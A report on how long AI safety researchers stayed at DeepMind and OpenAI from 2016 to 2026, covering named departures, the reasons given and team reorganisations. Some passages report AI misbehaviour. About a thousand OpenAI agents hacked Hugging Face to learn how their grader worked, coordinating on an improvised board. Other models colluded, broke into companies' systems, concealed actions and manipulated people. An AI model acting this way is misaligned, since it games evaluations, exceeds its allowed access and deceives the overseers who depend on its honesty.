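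These changes of research topic removed something she had disliked about the job. In her Future of Life Institute profile, she wrote that she sometimes envied AI researchers with more tangible problems and more immediate results. At that time she was working on the safety of machines that nobody had built yet, but by 2025 she could run experiments on the most advanced models available. She has also said that from the start she liked having supportive, highly motivated colleagues and none of the usual academic pressure to teach or apply for grants.

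Krakovna describes herself as a DeepMind research scientist on her forum profile, where the newest post concerns an incident in July 2026. About a thousand AI agents running inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the program grading them worked. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised. Two months later, Chughtai cited the incident when he announced that he had left DeepMind.

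### Tom Everitt

Everitt probably started in 2017 or 2018. He co-wrote DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, published in November 2017, and in 2018 he published a review of the AGI safety literature with Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, his doctoral supervisor. He has since kept to one broad subject, the use of causal reasoning to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do.

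His main tool is the causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows show what affects what. It contains the system's decision $D$, the outcome $U$ that the system tries to maximise, and other facts about the world. A system has an incentive to control some fact $X$ if the chart has a path of arrows

$$D \rightarrow X \rightarrow U$$

with or without other steps in between. Suppose a program chooses which articles to show people and tries to maximise clicks. Its choices affect readers' opinions, and readers' opinions affect what they click on, so the program has an incentive to change their opinions even though nobody asked it to. A designer who sees this path can try to remove it, for example by rewarding the program for the clicks it would have received if opinions had stayed as they were.

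This work is more abstract than Krakovna's. Everitt has said that its main value is in clarifying concepts such as influence, incentive and agency, and that it hardly matters whether it leads to practical algorithms. In some of his work, he asks what makes something an agent. He considers a thermostat an agent only in a borrowed sense, because its apparent purpose comes from its designers. He has also suggested that researchers in this area should pay more attention to human agency, which an AI system could reduce by changing what people value.

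The team still works on this subject. In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar report a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. They also describe new methods for measuring how far language models pursue goals. The latest firm evidence that Everitt works at DeepMind is from April 2025, when he co-authored a long paper on the company's approach to AGI safety. He could have left in the 20 months between then and December 2026.

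### Shane Legg and Rohin Shah

Legg has been a senior ally of the team for its whole existence, and he co-wrote the 2025 paper. But he is a founder, so his staying is weak evidence of how well DeepMind keeps its other researchers.

Shah was not one of the original members, but he has provided much of the continuity since, as one of the team's leaders from at least August 2024. In early 2025 he guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. He wrote *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* in 2024 with Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, and the July 2026 summary with Farquhar. Dragan did not sign the later summary, but this is only weak evidence that she had left.

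The 2026 summary also confirms that Neel Nanda leads the team's interpretability research. His group gave up most of its work on sparse autoencoders, an interpretability technique, after disappointing results, and the wider team moved toward problems in Google's current models. The team's leaders stayed through these changes.

### Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving

Leike was a theorist when he joined DeepMind. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists three pieces of his work from that year. One won the best student paper award at a leading conference on reasoning under uncertainty. It was about Thompson sampling, a method that lets a learning program balance trying new actions against repeating those that have worked. Another helped settle an old problem in game theory, and the third proposed a way to measure how thoroughly a program has explored its surroundings. Laurent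 Orseau, who co-wrote the prize-winning paper, already worked at DeepMind.

At DeepMind, Leike turned to practical methods for teaching programs what people want. He helped write *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the 2018 research agenda on reward modelling and the joint paper with OpenAI. By 2021 he had moved to OpenAI, where he took over the alignment team, so he spent at most about four years at DeepMind. It is unclear why he left. His departure mattered more than losing one researcher from a growing team usually would, because he had been central to DeepMind's research on learning from human feedback and continued that research at its main rival.

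Irving moved in the opposite direction, from OpenAI to DeepMind. He co-wrote OpenAI's September 2019 paper on fine-tuning language models, then led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. He therefore stayed at DeepMind for little more than four years, about as long as Leike. He started at the institute in April 2024 as a research director and later became its chief scientist.

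Irving has said he made this move because he thought that technical safety research was progressing too slowly, that AI developers and the rest of society were not coordinating enough, and that governments had a large part to play in fixing this. None of his stated reasons was a grievance against DeepMind. When he left, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy instead, because he believed the research required access to advanced models that only an AI developer could give.

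Irving now calls that belief "a bad take". He writes that some research is easiest to do inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But people in companies can easily come to think this research matters most. He blames this, together with shared culture and some groupthink, for the narrow range of strategies that company safety teams pursue. His criticism is of AI companies in general rather than DeepMind in particular, and he includes his own earlier "blinders" in it. About two years after he started at the institute, he announced that he would leave it too, for family reasons, and set up a nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area.

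It is less clear which other early members stayed. The 2025 paper does not list Pedro Ortega, the third of the researchers who joined in late 2016, as an author. It also does not list Richard Ngo, Ramana Kumar or Jonathan Uesato, who had all worked on safety at DeepMind. Ngo went on to work at OpenAI. The others had not necessarily left by 2025, because the paper also omits people who were writing safety papers at DeepMind that year, such as Mary Phuong and János Kramár.

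### Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels

Chughtai was a research engineer on AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind. His papers there included one with Nanda on how hard it is to test whether a lie detector for AI systems works. He left in July 2026 but said nothing in public until 14 September, when he wrote on X and LinkedIn that AI could "kill us all" and that people might be running out of time to prevent it, according to The Express Tribune's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Google did not respond to a request for comment.

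He argued that AI systems are becoming capable faster than researchers are learning to align them. The systems he had worked with when he entered the field in early 2022 were far weaker than those of 2026, but nobody had made comparable progress in training a system to reliably want what people want. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he treated the hacking of Hugging Face as an example of what could go wrong with a much more powerful system. He wanted AI companies to race less, disclose more and agree on a pace that society could handle.

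Chughtai was still optimistic that people could develop AI safely and said his next job would be devoted to this, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026). His LinkedIn profile listed his new employer as BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety.

Engels came to DeepMind from a doctoral programme, where he studied the inner workings of AI models under Max Tegmark. Tegmark had founded the Future of Life Institute with Krakovna and others. Engels's MATS profile, *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, describes his work on the safety team as alignment stress testing and post-training science, which examines how the later stages of training shape a model's behaviour. He left in the second half of August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and explained his decision on X about three weeks later.

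Engels wrote that all the AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and expect to get there by recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one. This process could bring enormous benefits if it were safe, but if alignment did not keep up, a flaw in one generation could carry over into more powerful successors. Engels thought recent incidents showed that current systems were not reliable enough to begin this process. Models had colluded with one another, broken into companies' systems, concealed what they were doing and manipulated people. He did not consider any of these incidents especially dangerous in itself.

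Engels called the probability of AI doing immense harm within five years frighteningly high, in the words of 凤凰网's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), but gave no precise estimate. He concluded that "we need more time". At METR he planned to study how misalignment arises during training, whether existing safeguards are good enough and whether the industry is likely to solve the problem. He joined at the same time as Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic. Both called for AI companies to be more open about incidents, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

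Chughtai's and Engels's public warnings are about the whole industry, and neither contains a specific complaint about DeepMind. Engels said that he had enjoyed working there and that his decision surprised some of his friends and family. He had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that his main objection was not to DeepMind's safety policies or pay. Chughtai's main example was a failure at OpenAI. Both wanted companies to slow down together, which DeepMind could not have arranged on its own. Still, DeepMind is one of the companies they were criticising, and people who leave do not always say everything they think about a former employer. Alex Turner objected to Google itself and resigned over its deal with the Pentagon, as he explains in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

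The timing of the warnings also has more to do with events outside DeepMind than inside it. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a similar warning that attracted wide attention, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. Chughtai had left DeepMind about two months before he spoke out, and Engels about three weeks before, so the debate cannot have been why they left, though it may have persuaded them to explain themselves.

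Fear of catastrophe also doesn't explain well who stays and who leaves, because many who stay share it. Evan Hubinger was working as a scientist at Anthropic when he responded to Coxon by putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The DeepMind safety team says its main subject is existential risk. Engels seems to have differed from the colleagues he left mainly in where he thought he could do most about the danger.

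Chughtai and Engels both left during a bad summer for DeepMind. In June, Fortune reported that two of the company's stars had announced their departures within 48 hours and that Google's shares had then fallen by more than 5%. Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) that co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August, after many employees had objected to company decisions and several senior researchers had left. Some of Axios' sources in the company blamed low morale for delays to DeepMind's next main model. Low morale could also have made it easier for safety researchers to leave, but neither man mentioned it in his public explanation.

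### The core and the rest of the team

The safety team's rapid growth means that most of its members cannot have had careers like Krakovna's. The member who put that growth at 39% in 2023 and 37% in 2024 up to August, in the discussion of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, had to choose one of several possible ways to define the team, but expected the others to give similar results. Even if nobody left during those 20 months, the share of the August 2024 team that had joined since the start of 2023 was

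$$1 - \frac{1}{1.39 \times 1.37} \approx 47\%$$

If the original members left at the same rate as DeepMind's new staff in general, using SignalFire's two-year retention rate of 78%, the share of newcomers rises to

$$1 - \frac{0.78^{20/24}}{1.39 \times 1.37} \approx 57\%$$

For a team of 40, that would mean 23 people had been there for less than two years and 17 for longer. Some of the newcomers may have moved from other parts of Google, particularly after the merger with Google Brain in 2023.

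*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google published in April 2025, lists 30 authors. The list doesn't quite match the safety team, since it includes people such as Allan Dafoe, who also ran a governance team, and Four Flynn, who works on cybersecurity. Only three of the 30 (Krakovna, Everitt and Legg) also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017.

At least four of the 30 were still at DeepMind in July 2026 or later: Krakovna, Shah, Farquhar and Nanda. At least one, Turner, had left. The other 25 are unconfirmed, so the group's retention could be anywhere from 13% to 97%. At DeepMind's company-wide rate, the expected number of departures between April 2025 and December 2026 would be

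$$30 \times \left(1 - 0.78^{20/24}\right) \approx 5.6$$

Unless the safety team retains people much better than the rest of the company, several more of the authors have probably left without a public statement. Resignations like Turner's and Engels's make news because of what the researchers say. When someone moves to another laboratory or another part of Google, the only public sign may be an updated profile.

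The publicity in 2026 could also make the team look less stable than it is. At the company-wide rate of departures, a team of 50 would lose about six people in a normal year. The three recent departures of safety researchers described here are half that number, so they are not a sign of an exodus, although there may have been others.

DeepMind's safety team has had continuity, but the evidence for it covers only a small group. Krakovna has been at DeepMind for ten years and Legg for at least 15, Everitt has probably stayed for most of a decade, and Shah has led the team through its recent growth. Many more people joined after 2022, and it is still unknown whether they will stay unusually long. The early researchers who left did so one at a time and years apart, so the team never had to replace most of its senior members at once.

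## The departures from OpenAI in 2020 and 2021

In the winter of 2020–21, OpenAI lost its vice president of research, its vice president of safety and policy, the head of its interpretability team and the leader of its main alignment team. At least eleven former employees soon joined Anthropic, a new rival. Most of the eleven had worked on building large language models or on policy, and nobody from the main alignment team went with them, although people often describe the departures as the safety team leaving to start its own company.

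### OpenAI's safety staff in 2020

OpenAI's main alignment group was the Reflection team, led by Paul Christiano. It had seven members in autumn 2020, when Christiano (2020) advertised for one or two more in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 that May and soon began selling access to it. The company had trained the model to predict the next word of internet text, and Christiano's team wanted it to try to help the user instead.

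The team put about 20% of its effort into applying known methods to the commercial product. Another 60% went into tasks that are too hard for people to judge unaided, such as summarising texts that the people checking the summaries don't have time to read. The team planned to have weaker models, working on short passages, help people oversee a stronger model working on long ones. About 70 people outside the team supplied answers and judgements for this research. The remaining 20% went into experiments with debates between people and into the unsolved conceptual problem of how a human overseer can use information that a model has and the overseer lacks.

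Christiano thought the commercial product helped his team. Customers were paying for GPT-3, so OpenAI lost money when the model was unhelpful and had a financial reason to adopt the team's results. Other people at OpenAI later cited commercial pressure as a reason for leaving.

Chris Olah ran a separate team on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and Tom Henighan was also on the technical safety staff. Geoffrey Irving had already gone to DeepMind, which left Christiano managing the alignment team. Daniela Amodei was vice president of safety and policy and, according to her LinkedIn profile, oversaw both the safety and the policy teams. Her brother Dario set the research direction with Ilya Sutskever and co-wrote the Reflection team's 2020 paper on summarisation. It is unclear whether Christiano reported to Daniela or Dario.

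### Who left

OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, a few weeks after telling staff at a meeting. According to the announcement, he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Olah and Jack Clark, the policy director, said on Twitter that they were leaving too. Readers of a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, collected more names over the following weeks, partly from LinkedIn profiles. The profiles listed Daniela Amodei's last month as December, Nicholas Joseph's as January and Amanda Askell's as February. Christiano announced his departure early in 2021.

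The new project became public on 28 May 2021, when Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as an AI safety and research company and said it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the funding round. Dario Amodei was chief executive and Daniela Amodei was president. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

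| Person | Work at OpenAI | Kind of job | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research; first leader of the safety team | Other research | Anthropic |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | Policy and operations | Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Led interpretability | Safety research | Anthropic |
| Tom Henighan | Technical staff, safety | Safety research | Anthropic |
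| Tom Brown | Led the engineering of GPT-3 | Other research | Anthropic |
| Sam McCandlish | Scaling laws | Other research | Anthropic |
| Ben Mann | GPT-3; safety and security working groups | Other research | Anthropic |
| Nicholas Joseph | Models that write code | Other research | Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Policy | Anthropic |
| Amanda Askell | Policy team | Policy | Anthropic |
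| Danny Hernandez | Policy team | Policy | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Led the alignment team | Safety research | Alignment Research Center |
| Jacob Jackson | Unclear | Unclear | His own project, same.energy |

Only two of the eleven who went to Anthropic had worked mainly on safety research. Five had done other research, much of it on GPT-3 or on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve with more data and computing power. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, had worked on scaling laws as a consultant to OpenAI, so he does not count as a departing employee.

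Job titles do understate the group's interest in safety. Dario Amodei had built the safety team, and McCandlish seems to have started at OpenAI as a fellow on it. Brown helped write the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and its 2019 sequel. (His departure means that at least five of the sequel's eight authors left OpenAI within five years.)

### Did the safety team leave for Anthropic?

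The best evidence against the popular account of the split comes from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which Jacob Hilton published in August 2022 while he was a researcher at the company. Of the seven people on the Reflection team at the time of the split, Hilton counted four who were still at OpenAI and none at Anthropic.

That is a fairly ordinary loss. OpenAI's company-wide retention rate, as SignalFire later estimated it, was 67% over two years. At that rate, the expected number of people remaining out of seven after 20 months would be

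$$7 \times 0.67^{20/24} \approx 5.0$$

At the departure rate from a later period, a team of seven would shrink to four or fewer about a third of the time by chance alone. This doesn't rule out something unusual, since the team was tiny and the rate may have been different in 2020 and 2021, but the figures don't show a mass walkout.

Long Ouyang and Jeffrey Wu were among those who stayed, and Wu did not resign until 2024. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy, also stayed until 2024. Christiano founded a nonprofit, and some other safety-minded employees joined another nonprofit, Redwood Research.

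Readers accepted Hilton's numbers but thought they gave the wrong impression. The three people who left Reflection included its leader. The count leaves out the interpretability team, whose head went to Anthropic, and the two executives who had overseen or helped to direct safety research. It also leaves out engineers and policy staff who had joined OpenAI because they were worried about AI and who might have influenced how seriously the company took the danger.

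These are good objections, but they don't show that nearly everyone went to Anthropic. If we count as safety staff the seven Reflection members plus every Anthropic recruit with a current safety role of some kind (both Amodeis, Olah, Henighan and Mann), then five of the 12 went to Anthropic (42%), four stayed and three went elsewhere. This calculation exaggerates Anthropic's share, because it adds five people who left and none of the interpretability researchers or other safety staff who remained.

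OpenAI lost most of the senior people responsible for safety. Of the four people named as leading or overseeing safety work in 2020, all but Christiano went to Anthropic.

### Christiano's departure

Christiano announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on 27 April 2021. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) describes it as a nonprofit that researches intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator wants. Three days later he answered questions about why he had left OpenAI.

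Christiano left mainly because he wanted to do more theoretical work and didn't think OpenAI was the best place for it. He wrote in *AMA* that he had always expected to return to theory and would probably have left earlier if Irving's departure had not put him in charge of the team. He had stayed to establish a group that could apply the best available alignment methods to the most advanced models, and by 2021 that group existed. Such a group would be useful whether alignment turned out to be fairly easy and the main danger was carelessness, or it turned out to be hard and somebody had to test new ideas.

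He also said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left around the same time as the others. Many of the people he used to talk to at OpenAI had gone, so he had less to gain by staying and more to gain from conversations outside. The company was reorganising its safety work anyway, so it seemed a good time to hand over his team. He said this might be a rationalisation.

Christiano declined to speak for the others who left. He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment research, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee.

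### The reasons given in 2020 and 2021

The public statements at the time were friendly. OpenAI said the new project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Dario Amodei thanked Sam Altman, the chief executive, in front of the staff and told them that everyone shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman said he looked forward to working with the new group and that OpenAI's focus on safety research had never been stronger.

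In the same announcement, OpenAI put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships to bring research, product and safety closer together. Murati said OpenAI would learn about safety by carefully using its models in products. OpenAI was thus tying its safety work more closely to its products just as Amodei's group was leaving for a project with less product work.

Anthropic's launch announcement did not mention OpenAI or any dispute. The Financial Times was the first to report a dispute, on the same day. Its article, *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021), traced the split to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and to tension between research and commercial interests.

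Commercialisation is therefore the only explanation supported by evidence from the time, but the leavers did not oppose scaling up language models or, in principle, releasing them. Several had built GPT-3, OpenAI's first commercial success. Their new company planned expensive research on large models, and Amodei said at its launch that it would eventually deploy them. The leavers may have objected to the pace at OpenAI, or to who made the decisions.

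A former OpenAI researcher gave some support to this reading in a 2022 comment on Hilton's post. The researcher wrote that OpenAI had sped up AI development without properly considering the downsides, that safety-minded staff had resisted several of the decisions responsible, and that this was "ultimately related to many departures though not directly my own". The researcher did not say which decisions or departures.

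### The reasons given later

Amodei later attributed his departure mainly to doubts about whether OpenAI's top leaders were sincere. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* summarises an interview in which he said he had led the GPT-3 project, but those leaders made the decisions about governance, safety studies and how to release models. He denied leaving over technical disagreements.

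In June 2026, Dario Amodei said in Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026) that disagreements about safety were real but "not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said it was hard to continue at OpenAI because of a pattern of dishonesty and the feeling that people's values were not what they claimed. He saw no point in arguing with someone he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share.

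This is a chief executive talking about his main competitor more than five years after the event. In the same answer he said that the market and public opinion would settle which company was right. But the warm words of 2020 are weak evidence that he trusted Altman then, because people who are about to start a company have good reason to leave politely. A reader of Hilton's post also noted that some former staff had signed agreements not to disparage OpenAI. It is unclear whether Amodei's group had.

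Notes from Amodei's years at OpenAI suggest that his distrust began while he was there. The New Yorker drew on more than 200 pages of them for an investigation in April 2026, according to Tech Brew. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. When OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to it. According to a passage from the magazine quoted by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei discovered as the deal was closing that it let Microsoft block any merger. Microsoft could then have stopped OpenAI from merging with the safer project, which would have made the promise much less valuable.

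The notes also describe Altman accusing the Amodeis of plotting a coup and saying he had heard this on good authority from a senior executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied having said so. Altman then denied making the accusation, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman told the magazine that he remembered it differently and had accused them only of "political behavior".

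Even if the notes are accurate, they record one side's view. Amodei stayed for about 18 months after the Microsoft deal, leading OpenAI's most important project, so what he saw as a broken assurance cannot alone have been enough to make him leave. It was more likely one of several grievances that built up.

Altman has given a vaguer explanation for the loss of safety researchers over the years. He told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of the established AI safety field, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. This is consistent with a clash of outlook, but it does not address the charge of dishonesty.

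### Why they left together

Unlike DeepMind's early leavers, the Anthropic group left within a few months of one another, for a project they had started planning before OpenAI announced any departures. Their leader had directed research across the company, and many of them had already worked together on GPT-3 and scaling laws.

The kind of research they did also made it difficult to leave OpenAI individually. Training a large language model takes a team of engineers and a lot of computing power, and Anthropic said its $124 million would go toward such research. A researcher who wanted to keep doing it outside OpenAI needed colleagues and investors, or a job at one of the few other companies that could afford it. Christiano, who wanted to work on theory, could do so at a small nonprofit.

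Joseph, who had worked on code models at OpenAI, later made a more general argument for staying together. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said the best way to make AI go well was to gather people who care about the same thing. He argued that five people working together learn from one another, build trust and avoid the repeated work that may happen when they work separately. The interviewer pointed out that safety-minded people concentrated in one company can't influence the others, but Joseph still thought the benefits were huge.

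If safety researchers value their colleagues this much, each departure gives the rest another reason to leave. Christiano describes this happening to him, though he had no plans to join Anthropic and left mainly for a different reason. This effect would also help explain how a dispute between a few executives and Altman could lead people who had no part in it to leave OpenAI.

### Rebuilding under Leike

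Jan Leike, formerly of DeepMind, joined OpenAI in January 2021 and took over from Christiano. The Reflection team became the Alignment team. Christiano said that by the end of April the team was continuing under Leike and OpenAI had started some similar efforts elsewhere in the company.

The team's first big success was InstructGPT, which came from the research programme the team had inherited. It was a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, using the method the two laboratories had developed together in 2017. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and Wu, who had stayed through the departures, were the lead authors.

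In August 2022 Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers, compared with 100 people working on capabilities and 15 on policy. Only four members of the old Reflection team were still at the company, so at least 26 of the 30 had come from outside or from other parts of OpenAI.

Some readers thought 30 was too high. One estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten people working full-time on safety, because he saw InstructGPT and WebGPT, a model that could search the web, mainly as ways to improve products. Others replied that several of the people behind these projects cared a great deal about safety, whatever the effect of their work. The dispute makes it hard to say how much larger the new team was than the old one, since the seven members of Reflection had also spent part of their time improving OpenAI's product.

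OpenAI also brought in people with different backgrounds. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took a year's leave in 2022 to work on the theory of alignment with Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman, another of OpenAI's founders. In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson asked what his field, computational complexity, could contribute, and admitted that he didn't know. Richard Ngo, previously at DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo joined the policy side to study how advanced AI might develop.

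Leike's team had a more ambitious plan than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described a plan to train AI systems with human feedback, then build systems that help people evaluate other AI. The final goal was an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. In July 2023 OpenAI gave this task to the Superalignment team and set out to hire dozens more researchers and engineers for it.

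## The departures from OpenAI in 2024 and after

Most of the safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 had joined after the departures of 2020 and 2021 and belonged to the group that formed under Jan Leike, so the company lost two successive groups in about four years. Exceptions included Jeffrey Wu, who had been on Paul Christiano's team in 2020, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI since its founding. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people from a third group, who had joined after the second broke up.

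### The end of Superalignment

When OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave Leike and Sutskever, then chief scientist, four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Leike said in an interview that year that the team had about 20 people. OpenAI had many other safety staff, but most of them worked on methods such as RLHF and the safety of existing products. Research on future systems therefore depended heavily on one small team and the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

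Some members of the team left before its leaders did. William Saunders resigned early in 2024, and that summer he told an interviewer that he had not wanted to end up working for the Titanic of AI. In April OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information.

Aschenbrenner gave his account in June, which thezvi discussed in *OpenAI #8*. He said the leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after checking it for sensitive material. He had also sent board members a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and he believed this had counted against him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his dismissal. Izmailov does not seem to have given a public account.

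Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated that OpenAI had lost nearly half its AGI safety staff, also left in April. He no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AGI approached. He told Goldman that he had begun to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023 and should have gone then. Some accounts date his departure about a month too late, which makes several months of separate resignations look like a walkout. On 15 May, for example, the writer Gary Marcus posted that Kokotajlo, Saunders, Sutskever and Leike had all left "over the last week or so". Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, reproduced the post but gave the correct month for Kokotajlo.

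Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May, and Leike resigned within hours. Sutskever had joined other directors in dismissing Sam Altman the previous November and had hardly appeared in public since Altman's return. In his farewell, he nevertheless endorsed OpenAI's leaders, wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and said he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only stated aim is to build safe superintelligence, so he may have had more doubts about OpenAI than he expressed.

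By 17 May OpenAI had folded its Superalignment team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). The team had existed for ten months and had more than three years left to meet its goal.

### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

At first Leike posted only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained why in a series of posts on X. He had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to learn how to control systems much smarter than people. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point.

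Leike wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He thought these problems were hard and did not believe the company was on course to solve them. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, sometimes without enough computing power, and that its research had become harder and harder to do.

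Jan Leike's most quoted complaint was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous, that OpenAI had taken on an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, and that it had to become a company that puts safety first. He ended by urging the remaining employees to act with the seriousness their work deserved and to change the company's culture.

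Leike complained about how OpenAI divided its effort. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, as Dario Amodei later did when explaining the earlier split. Leike's statement is better evidence than Amodei's because he made it within days of leaving and was describing a team he had run. He had some stake in the matter, though, since he joined Anthropic later that month, and most of what he wrote is a judgement about priorities that outsiders can't easily check. His complaint about computing power is easier to test because OpenAI had promised his team a specific share.

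Altman replied the same day, agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and saying the company was committed to doing it. On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. They wrote that OpenAI had helped to alert the world to the risks of AGI and had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely. They said that nobody had a proven plan for reaching AGI, so the company would need rigorous testing, strong security and close attention to how its models behaved in use. They also said they were willing to delay releases to meet OpenAI's safety standards. They did not respond to Leike's comments about computing power.

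OpenAI also announced a Safety and Security Committee that May to advise on critical decisions about all its projects. When Goldman reported in August on the continuing departures, a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

### The rest of 2024

In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other ways of raising a concern have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that about half of the signatories withheld their names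 and that only two had worked at DeepMind, one of whom was still there. DeepMind's staff may have been less worried about their employer, or people from OpenAI may simply have organised the letter and asked their own colleagues first.

Goldman names eight more people who left OpenAI over the summer: John Schulman, Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns, Jonathan Uesato, Todor Markov, Steven Bills, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Yuri Burda. Uesato, like Leike, had earlier worked on safety at DeepMind. These eight, together with Sutskever, Leike and the four who had left by the end of April, make 14 people, which matches the net loss implied by Kokotajlo's estimate. The match may be partly luck, since it is unclear whether he would have counted all 14 as AGI safety staff.

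Kokotajlo suspected that many of those who left agreed with him that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Schulman's case is a reason to be careful about such guesses. He had taken over the company's alignment work after Leike left, and in August he moved to Anthropic. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and was not leaving because OpenAI lacked support for alignment research. Leike, who had left for Anthropic three months earlier, had complained of a lack of support.

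Several people who worked on policy left in the autumn. Miles Brundage, who had been at OpenAI since before the Anthropic split, resigned in October, and his AGI Readiness team closed. He wanted to be independent and to publish more freely, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. Richard Ngo, who had worked with him on governance, resigned in November. Unanswered questions about the events of the previous year had made it harder for Ngo to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run.

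Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, also left in November. She had been at OpenAI for almost seven years and said she was ready for something new. She later joined Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, also left that month but did not announce it until January 2025. He then wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him and that the race to AGI was a very risky gamble (Nolan, 2025). Like the two researchers who left DeepMind in 2026, he criticised the whole industry, arguing that even a laboratory that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would come under pressure from others that cut corners.

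### The reorganisations of 2025 and 2026

Fewer safety staff left publicly in 2025. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to a Gizmodo timeline, and moved to Anthropic. She studied how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, so her departure is weak evidence about OpenAI's work on future systems.

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team and moved its seven members to other jobs. Joshua Achiam, whom Altman had announced as the team's leader in September 2024, became chief futurist. The team did not do technical research, so OpenAI lost little technical safety work by closing it. In the same month, Tech Brew (2026) reported the exit of an employee who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about protections against child exploitation. That dispute was about a product,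 so this exit also falls outside a count of technical safety staff.

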